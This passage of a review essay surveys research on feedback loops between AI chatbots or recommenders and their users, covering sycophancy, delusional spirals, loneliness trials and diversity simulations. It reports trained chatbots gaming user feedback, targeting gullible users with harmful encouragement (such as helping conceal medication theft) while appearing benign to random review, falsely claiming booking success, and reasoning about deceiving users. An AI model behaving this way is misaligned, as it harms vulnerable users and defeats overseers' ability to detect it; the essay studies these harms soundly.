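| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | A booking that seemed to go well, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Advice that led to the action, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
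| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model described this as a temporary loan and explained how to avoid notice. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

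Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation is likely to reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated this part with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information it received. It gave them harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice, so a reviewer who sampled its conversations at random would mostly see good ones.

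In the main experiment, the background information hinted that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model didn't need this hint. When the two groups differed only in whether they preferred red or blue, it learned to use that preference to tell them apart. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to judge from the conversation which users were gameable, and it made more mistakes. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

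Neither of the remedies in the study was reliable. The first mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations hardly fell, but the models did better on standard safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour in any case. When 2% of users were gameable, the models' scores were the same as before training.

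The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried asking the judge a plain question about harmfulness, giving it a written set of principles, having it rate conversations on a five-point scale, and reusing the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge tended to fail to flag this, even though it had been told that users could not see the failed tool calls.

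Most of this behaviour differs from the investment in the two-day example. In the therapy and political settings the model produced a single reply, so it could not benefit later from changing the user. It learned what an already susceptible person would reward. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and think "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes in the user. The advice setting is closer to the original argument, because the chatbot's first reply changed what the user did, which affected later ratings. Attempts to train over as many as ten turns were too unstable to increase the harm, so the study provides little evidence about slow influence.

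The paper's main weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably turn out well are unrealistic. A language model's ratings may also differ from a person's. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm if some users reward it, but they don't measure how many real users do. For evidence from people, the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

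### When the system cannot tell users apart

Targeting requires some way to tell who wants what. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model lacks this information. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users between 0 and 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

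The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters, in effect, that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and stayed about the same when there were none. The models could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others, but they endorsed both groups more readily. Asking to be told if they were wrong did not measurably protect at-fault posters. Endorsement of them rose by 11 points when they asked and by 13 when they didn't.

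When users' goals were stated during training, the model mostly targeted those who wanted validation, much as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed at least 96% of these posters, whether or not they were at fault, and was harsher than the original model towards at-fault posters with other goals. Hiding users' traits from a model may therefore prevent targeting, but the harm can then spread to everyone else. The two studies disagree on whether an arbitrary trait can lead to targeting. An arbitrary label for the type of user did not in the single run where Zhang and colleagues tried it, whereas favourite colour did for Williams and colleagues.

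This study also relied on simulated users and mostly on one model, but it found a similar pattern in models that other teams had released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of six usable empathetic models endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did, although the models also differed in other ways.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition under which training on human preferences increases sycophancy. This happens when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highly rated answers than among its answers overall. Suppose 30% of a model's possible replies agree with a user's mistake, but 50% of the best-rated ones do. Training that makes the best-rated replies more likely will also make agreement with the mistake more likely. A slight bias in the ratings can be enough, even if no rater consistently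 prefers flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition, combined with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of the user made the problem worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

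Several checks before the launch could have caught this. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a random group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update.

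The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when an A/B test looks good.

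*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first warning signs to March 2025, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails came before the April update, so restoring the earlier version may not have removed the whole problem. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the new model but was overruled when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

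The episode supports part of the incentive argument, because ratings from real users probably pushed a deployed model towards behaviour its developer did not want, as the simulations had suggested. But a thumbs-up rewards one reply, and OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the model had learned to change people so that they would give better ratings later. The return rates are more relevant to that possibility because they measure what users do after the conversation ends.

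One fix OpenAI announced in its first account was to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This makes sense if people come to regret flattery they enjoyed at first. But it also lengthens the horizon, and as the two-day example shows, a longer horizon can reward a system for changing the user. Whether the fix helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction and whether months of use have already changed the person reporting it.

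### Selection between versions

Developers can bring back a long horizon after removing it from training. Suppose a company trains several versions of the feed in the two-day example to maximise only the next click. By chance, one of them shows a political clip on the first day. On the second day, the chance of a click on another political clip is 80%, so this version keeps showing them. The company then runs a 30-day A/B test, in which this version earns 23.5 clicks per user and the others earn 15. It releases this version and trains the next ones from it, so it is selecting for clicks over a month even though it trained each version to maximise only the next click.

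Meta's social chatbots have gone through a process with this structure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reinforcement learning was myopic in that it optimised only the next reply to a fixed conversation history. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. Meta then compared each new version with the current one in seven-day A/B tests of user engagement. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much they used them.

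Version 12 was the exception. On user conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but use fell by 2.9%. Training had exploited errors in the reward model, which the A/B test with real users revealed. A/B tests can therefore protect against this kind of gaming, but they also select more reliably for engagement itself.

Nie and colleagues also considered training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings but decided against it. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict the ratings learned to favour flattery. They compared this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The team still used the predictions as an extra score when choosing example replies for the chatbot to learn from.

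Feedback also came through conversation histories. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot imitated and amplified the style of earlier turns. Training on conversations with the latest version increased the amount of use by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older versions. Each version therefore helped produce the next one's training data, even though the training objective covered only single replies.

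The resemblance to Krueger and colleagues' outer loop is suggestive, but Nie and colleagues don't draw the comparison or report whether users' preferences changed. People may have used the characters more because the conversations were better. There were also only eight rounds of selection, few compared with the number that population-based training runs automatically, and a seven-day test cannot reward changes whose benefits take months to appear. A company that retrained daily and tested for longer would apply much stronger selection.

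Myopic training still removes one incentive to influence users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender gave up clicks early in the session to gain more later, and a system rewarded only for the next click would have no reason to learn that strategy unless something else selected for it. But myopic training doesn't prevent accidental changes in users or feedback gaming, which worked in single-reply conversations.

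### Whether the system has to intend it

None of these mechanisms requires a system to want anything from its users. In population-based training, the learners that cooperated did so by chance, and the selection rule made more copies of them. The models trained by Zhang and colleagues endorsed more people because the average user rewarded endorsement.

More capable models can at least state reasons for what they do. Williams and colleagues let a chatbot trained in the therapy setting write private notes before replying. The notes almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often described deceiving the user for the user's own good. Openly harmful motives were rare. Training had not used such notes, but it had still changed them to support whatever behavior it rewarded. The notes seem to show intent, but a model's written reasoning can differ from the process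 that produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

Kasirzadeh and Evans avoid the problem by defining user tampering without reference to intent. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by switching the effect off. A platform cannot make it directly, because recommendations change all its users. The definition also leaves out accidental influence. A feed that polarises people without gaining from it could recommend the same items with or without the effect, in which case it would not count as exploiting tampering, however much it changed its users.

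## What do these loops do to a single person?

Most of the experiments in the previous section used simulated users, and few studies of real people follow a whole loop. Short experiments can establish cause because researchers decide who gets which system. Studies of long use mostly compare people who chose how much to use a system, and those people may have differed from the start.

### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

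Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how often 11 language models and human advisers endorse what someone has done or plans to do. The models did so 49% more often on average. This probably means percentage points, because the paper's chart gives the models' lead as a difference from the human rate, which was 39% on general advice questions. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%. The rates exclude replies that took no clear side.

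Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such endorsement. Each compared a sycophantic adviser with one that disapproved of the participant's behaviour. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Set-up | People | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
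|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat of eight turns about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label measurably changed these effects, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

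People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic adviser. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. If a company trains on ratings or selects versions by return rates, this preference closes the loop by reinforcing sycophancy.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Each participant had only one exchange, and the main outcomes are stated intentions, including whether people would use the adviser again, so the experiments did not observe the loop repeating.

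Earlier experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) followed a bias for longer. People judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. Their judgements leaned slightly towards sad, an algorithm trained on them leaned further, and new participants who saw the algorithm's answers shifted towards sad too. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, cites this work as evidence that repeated exchanges can amplify biases. But the algorithm learned the bias from one group and passed it to another, so this part of the work does not show a system adapting to one person.

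### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. He had no history of mental illness. Researchers call this delusional spiralling, in which a user becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot.

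Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this can happen to someone who reasons well. The user in their model is an ideal Bayesian, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. This user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50% for each. In the model, the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

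1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, in proportion to their confidence in it.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks it at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion just voiced, even if the bot has to invent it.
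4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The letter π stands for the share of sycophantic replies. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50 to 70% for leading models.

Each reported fact multiplies the odds in favour of the opinion it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, a user passes 99% confidence in the falsehood after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it, because 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot, but significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they affected half of all users. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage at every level, so part of the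 harm comes from the feedback and not just from the false information.

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from inventing anything. It can then only choose which of its two true facts to report, but that still leaves it some influence. If the user voices the falsehood, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one fact supports it. If the user voices the truth, a fact favouring the falsehood gets through only when both facts favour it, which has a 16% chance (0.4²). For a bot that is always sycophantic but never lies, these settings imply the following:

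| User's confidence in the falsehood | Chance that the next fact supports it, impartial bot | Chance that the next fact supports it, truthful sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |

When a user's confidence in the falsehood is below about 71%, the sycophant's facts still move them towards the truth on average. Above that threshold, the facts move them further away. Interest in the first worked example similarly grew by itself once the gain passed a threshold. Three more facts for the falsehood than against it are enough to take a user from 50% past the threshold. The threshold is higher at lower values of π, and there is none when π is below about 0.42. Even then, sycophancy increases the number of users who go astray by chance, and in the simulations the increase was significant from π = 0.1.

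Warning the user also helps but does not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows how sycophantic replies work and estimates π and the truth together. Spirals became much rarer, but with a bot that could lie they were still more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the bot flattered so often that the user noticed and stopped trusting it. A sycophantic bot that told only the truth misled informed users more often than one that could lie, probably because choosing among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces.

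Knowing the bot's strategy doesn't fully protect the user, because the user never learns which replies were sycophantic. A moderately sycophantic bot is still informative, so ignoring it would be a mistake, but a user who gives it the right weight on average will sometimes give it too much. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

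The remaining risk to the informed user, however, is small. By a general theorem of probability, someone who starts at even odds and correctly models the bot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very low rate affects many people when a billion use the product. Real users are also unlikely to have a correct model. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

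This study used a simulated user and no human participants. Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well a person could resist a spiral, but this holds only if the person has no other source of information. The simulated user cannot ask a doctor, talk to a friend or lose interest. The model shows that a spiral can occur without poor reasoning, but not how often spirals occur.

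### Conversations that ended badly

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. One of the 19 died by suicide. The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had a language model label every message. In a sample of 560 labels, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

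More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed to be sentient in all but one log. Some of the responses resemble a reinforcing loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages.

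The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Moore and colleagues selected the logs by outcome, excluding those without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group. The same habits may be common in conversations that harm nobody, so the study cannot show which of them are dangerous. It also cannot show the direction of causation. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to elicit one. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, suggests that feeling understood may itself make a person trust the chatbot too much, whatever the chatbot has agreed with. It also warns that researchers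 use "sycophancy" for several different things, including endorsing a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring an emotion. A remedy that reduces one of these may not reduce the others.

### Two to four weeks of use

Delusions are an extreme outcome. For ordinary users, researchers have mostly studied loneliness, and their findings depend on when they measure it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, but that the relief is temporary.

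Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested for a more lasting effect by randomly assigning 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive bot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by 9% among those who texted a student and by 2% among both those who used the bot and those who kept a journal (The Indian Express, *Can AI fix loneliness?*). Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's support. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and they note that isolated elderly people, who have fewer alternatives than students, might benefit more.

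*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (open, personal or non-personal). On average, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain both changes.

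People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), with less social contact (−0.05) and more emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10), even after adjusting for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a required minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness during the month may have led to heavy use, and a feedback loop would involve both.

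The randomised part of the trial is also harder to interpret than it looks. For a given amount of daily use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though the advantage faded with longer use. But voice also increased daily use, from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Because the treatment changed how much people used the chatbot, adjusting for use can distort the estimate of the treatment's effect.

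Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided the problem of self-chosen use by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. After two weeks, the 14-day group was about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Two weeks after the 14-day group resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16. During the break, the 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

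This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use affects people's social lives, since 84.4% of participants used AI mainly for productivity. But the effect is small and its size uncertain. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had planned the study to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, and that 125 people did not finish the two-week phase. Participants also knew whether they were abstaining, which may have influenced how they rated their loneliness. And the experiment removed the whole product, so it does not show how much of the effect came from adaptation. People could also turn to an assistant instead of a colleague if it gave everyone the same answers.

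### Companions and longer use

Evidence on long-term use of AI companions comes from observation, because nobody has randomly assigned people to years with one. A Stanford study of Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to AI characters, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on August 4, 2026. It covered 1,131 adult users in the United States and 464,687 messages from 237 of them, according to Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026). People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and they were also lonelier and less satisfied with their lives.

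PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reported that just under 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, yet half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the transcripts involved emotional and social support. Some conversations had gradually developed into relationships, even though the user did not describe them that way. A feedback loop could produce this kind of slow change, but people may also have been reluctant to report such relationships.

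The study also found lower well-being among people who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), this link was strongest for those with the fewest people to talk to. The essay concludes that confiding in a machine makes people worse off, but the data do not support so strong a claim, because people in distress have more to confide and may turn to a chatbot for that reason. Yutong Zhang, who led the study, said that AI may not cause people's problems, but it may not make them happier either.

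Researchers at Aalto University analysed public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 active users of Replika, a companion app, from the year before they started using it and the year after, according to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*. Compared with users of other models and people without an AI companion, the Replika users came to write more about relationships, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

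A record of each person's earlier posts improves on a single survey because it supplies a baseline, but it does not rule out other events at the time as the cause of a change. In interviews, 18 users said they had turned to AI during loneliness, bereavement or a break-up, any of which could have made their later posts gloomier even without a chatbot. A comparison group solves this problem only if its members were going through similar troubles at the same time. Some interviewees also found the companion useful, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation with a manager.

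### Loops with an agreed target

Some feedback loops clearly help the person inside them. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, so patients must dose themselves with it to keep their blood glucose within a safe range. A closed-loop insulin system takes over part of this work, using a balancing loop in which the controlled process is the patient's body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump gives more or less insulin based on that prediction.

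Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They randomly assigned 112 patients to the closed loop and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Over six months, the closed-loop group spent 71% of the time in the target range, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Because both groups had a pump and a sensor, the difference reflects the automatic response. None of the chatbot trials above makes the equivalent comparison, between the same chatbot with its adaptation on and off.

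Chatbots can help too. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial supports the treatment as a whole but provides little evidence about the role of adaptation. Researchers also develop health apps that determine from moment to moment whether to send a prompt, such as a suggestion to take a walk. They can test these decisions by repeatedly randomising whether the same person gets a prompt.

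The insulin system differs from a companion app in its goal and in who chose it. Doctors set the target range before the loop starts, and the patient accepts it along with the treatment. The sensor measures something very close to the quantity that matters, and the system is not rewarded when the patient uses more insulin or looks at the screen more often. Its feedback is also a physical measurement, whereas a chatbot scored on approval can change the judgement of the person scoring it.

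A well-meant target is not enough if the system measures the wrong thing. Sam, the bot in the student trial, had instructions to be a supportive friend, and it improved students' mood without reducing their loneliness. A companion designed more like the insulin system might set a goal with its user, such as seeing friends twice a week, check whether that happens, and encourage shorter conversations if it does not. The user would have to choose the goal at the start, because after months of use, a preference for staying in and talking to the companion could be one that the companion induced.

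## What changes when the loop runs over millions of people?

Most of the loops described so far involve one user. On a large service, users share a model, read one another's posts and compete for the same attention, so one person's response can change what happens to somebody else. Scaling up results from a single user would miss these effects.

### Shared models and shared interests

A recommender usually trains on all its users' responses together. ItemKNN, one of the simplest methods, recommends items that tend to appear in the same people's histories. Suppose many people who watch baking videos also finish videos about crash diets. After retraining, the model will recommend crash diet videos to other baking fans, including some who have never shown interest in dieting. Each viewer contributes very little to this association, and none can remove it alone. Someone who skips every diet video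 may clear them from their own feed, but the model will still recommend them to others.

A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that algorithmic curation concentrates users' engagement on the accounts that similar users favour. When curation was removed, users engaged less on average but spread their engagement more evenly over the accounts they already followed.

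Users also influence one another directly. In the first worked example, a user's extra interest in baking shrank by 5% a round when the feed's gain was 0.5. Suppose now that two friends use this feed, and that in each round each of them picks up a tenth of the other's interest by talking about it. If x and y are their interests, then

x(t+1) = (a + b·g) · x(t) + c · y(t)

where c = 0.1, and the same equation holds for y with the two letters exchanged. If both friends start at 1, each round multiplies both interests by a + b·g + c.

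| What sustains the interest | Factor per round | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feed nor friend | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Friend only | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Feed only | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Feed and friend | 1.05 | 2.65 |

Interest fades with the feed alone or the friend alone, but grows with both. Adding the friend lowers the gain at which interest starts to grow from about 0.67 to 0.33, so a company that tested the feed on isolated users could set the gain too high. These figures are invented, and real friends may also dampen each other's enthusiasms.

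### Producers who adapt to the ranking

People who make content respond to the ranking too. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that users adapt what they express towards whatever earns high engagement. If angry posts get more attention, people write more of them, and the recommender then has more angry posts to choose from. Switching to a chronological feed doesn't fully protect a reader, because the ranking has already influenced what people write.

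Experiments on individual users largely miss this effect. If researchers move 1,000 people to a chronological feed, the accounts those people follow still write for a much larger audience that the algorithm serves, so the supply of posts barely changes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that, for this reason, their audit of Twitter may understate the long-term effects of ranking. They did not measure how producers adapt, and Lerman's paper is a theoretical framework without new data, so neither paper shows how large the effect is.

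### Small differences that become large

In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by previous downloads, early favourites got better positions and therefore more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between runs with identical settings. Its quality, which the researchers measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly.

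How much an early lead grows depends on how strongly the ranking rewards it. Suppose two groups of musicians make equally good songs, but one group happens to get 52% of the first downloads. If each round of downloads divides in proportion to the previous round, the split stays at 52 to 48 on average. But top positions may attract disproportionate attention. If downloads instead divide in proportion to the squares of the previous shares, the leading group's share rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% over the next five rounds.

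Lerman argues that small initial biases related to prestige, gender or group membership can grow into large inequalities in this way. The ranking in the example doesn't use group membership, so an audit that checked only whether equally popular songs received equal treatment would find nothing wrong.

Real feeds also concentrate attention, though not always because of a loop. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared algorithmic and chronological feeds for the same Twitter users and found that influence was substantially more centralised in the algorithmic feeds. Much of the difference came from the account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner.

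### Rare harms

Suppose a system seriously harms 0.1% of its users. With 1,000 users, that is one person. YouTube has about 247 million regular users in the United States, according to Paul in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. The same rate would mean 247,000 people there, and a million people among a billion users.

These totals are only the individual rate multiplied by the number of users, but they make rare harms important, and small studies are inadequate for detecting those. If a harm affects 0.1% of people, a trial with 1,000 participants has a 37% chance of including nobody who suffers it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A single case would not show that the system caused the harm. If the harm affects 0.1% of people without the system and 0.2% with it, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The month-long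 ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants in total.

A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. For example, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained singled out 2% of simulated users.

### Individual and collective diversity

Imagine four customers who each buy a different product and nothing else. A recommender persuades all four to split their purchases between coffee and vitamins. Each customer now buys two products instead of one, but the group buys two instead of four. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

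In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated the loop between shoppers and a recommender, using the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. For two simulated years, customers chose either from a list of 20 recommendations or independently. The adoption rate is the share of choices made from the list. Every month, the recommender retrained on all customers' recent purchases.

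The simulation measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread equally across products and approaches 1 when one product accounts for nearly all of them. Each person's own purchases became more even on average as adoption went from none to full, with the average individual coefficient falling by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, purchases across the whole group became less even.

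The two extremes were LightGCN, which learns from the network linking customers to products, and NeuMF, a neural network that gave the most accurate recommendations. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Collective diversity fell by 28%, and the average overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110%. With NeuMF, collective diversity was about the same as without recommendations, and overlap fell by 33%, so a shared model doesn't always make people more alike.

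*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), by the same team, extends the work to eight recommenders and adds music listening. The table compares full adoption with no adoption after two simulated years.

| Measure | Amazon (1,021 customers) | Last.fm (366 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Small changes, with gains for some recommenders | Rises with every recommender |
| Collective diversity | Generally falls | Changes little |
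| Overlap between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |

In the 2026 paper, individual diversity fell throughout the two years at every adoption rate, including zero, where customers ignored the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory, but recommendations can't explain a decline that also happened without them. A more likely cause is the simulation's model of independent choice, which draws 40% of a person's options from their own past favourites and another 40% from popular items. At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who followed recommendations still had more even consumption than in the baseline with no adoption.

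But consumption can become more even without becoming more varied. The individual coefficient covers only products the person has bought. Someone who buys coffee ten times and vitamins ten times scores 0, the score for maximum diversity. Someone who buys coffee 11 times and nine other products once each scores 0.45, despite buying five times as many kinds of product. Barlacchi and colleagues make a related point about one recommender on Last.fm, where listeners had mostly redistributed their attention among artists they already knew.

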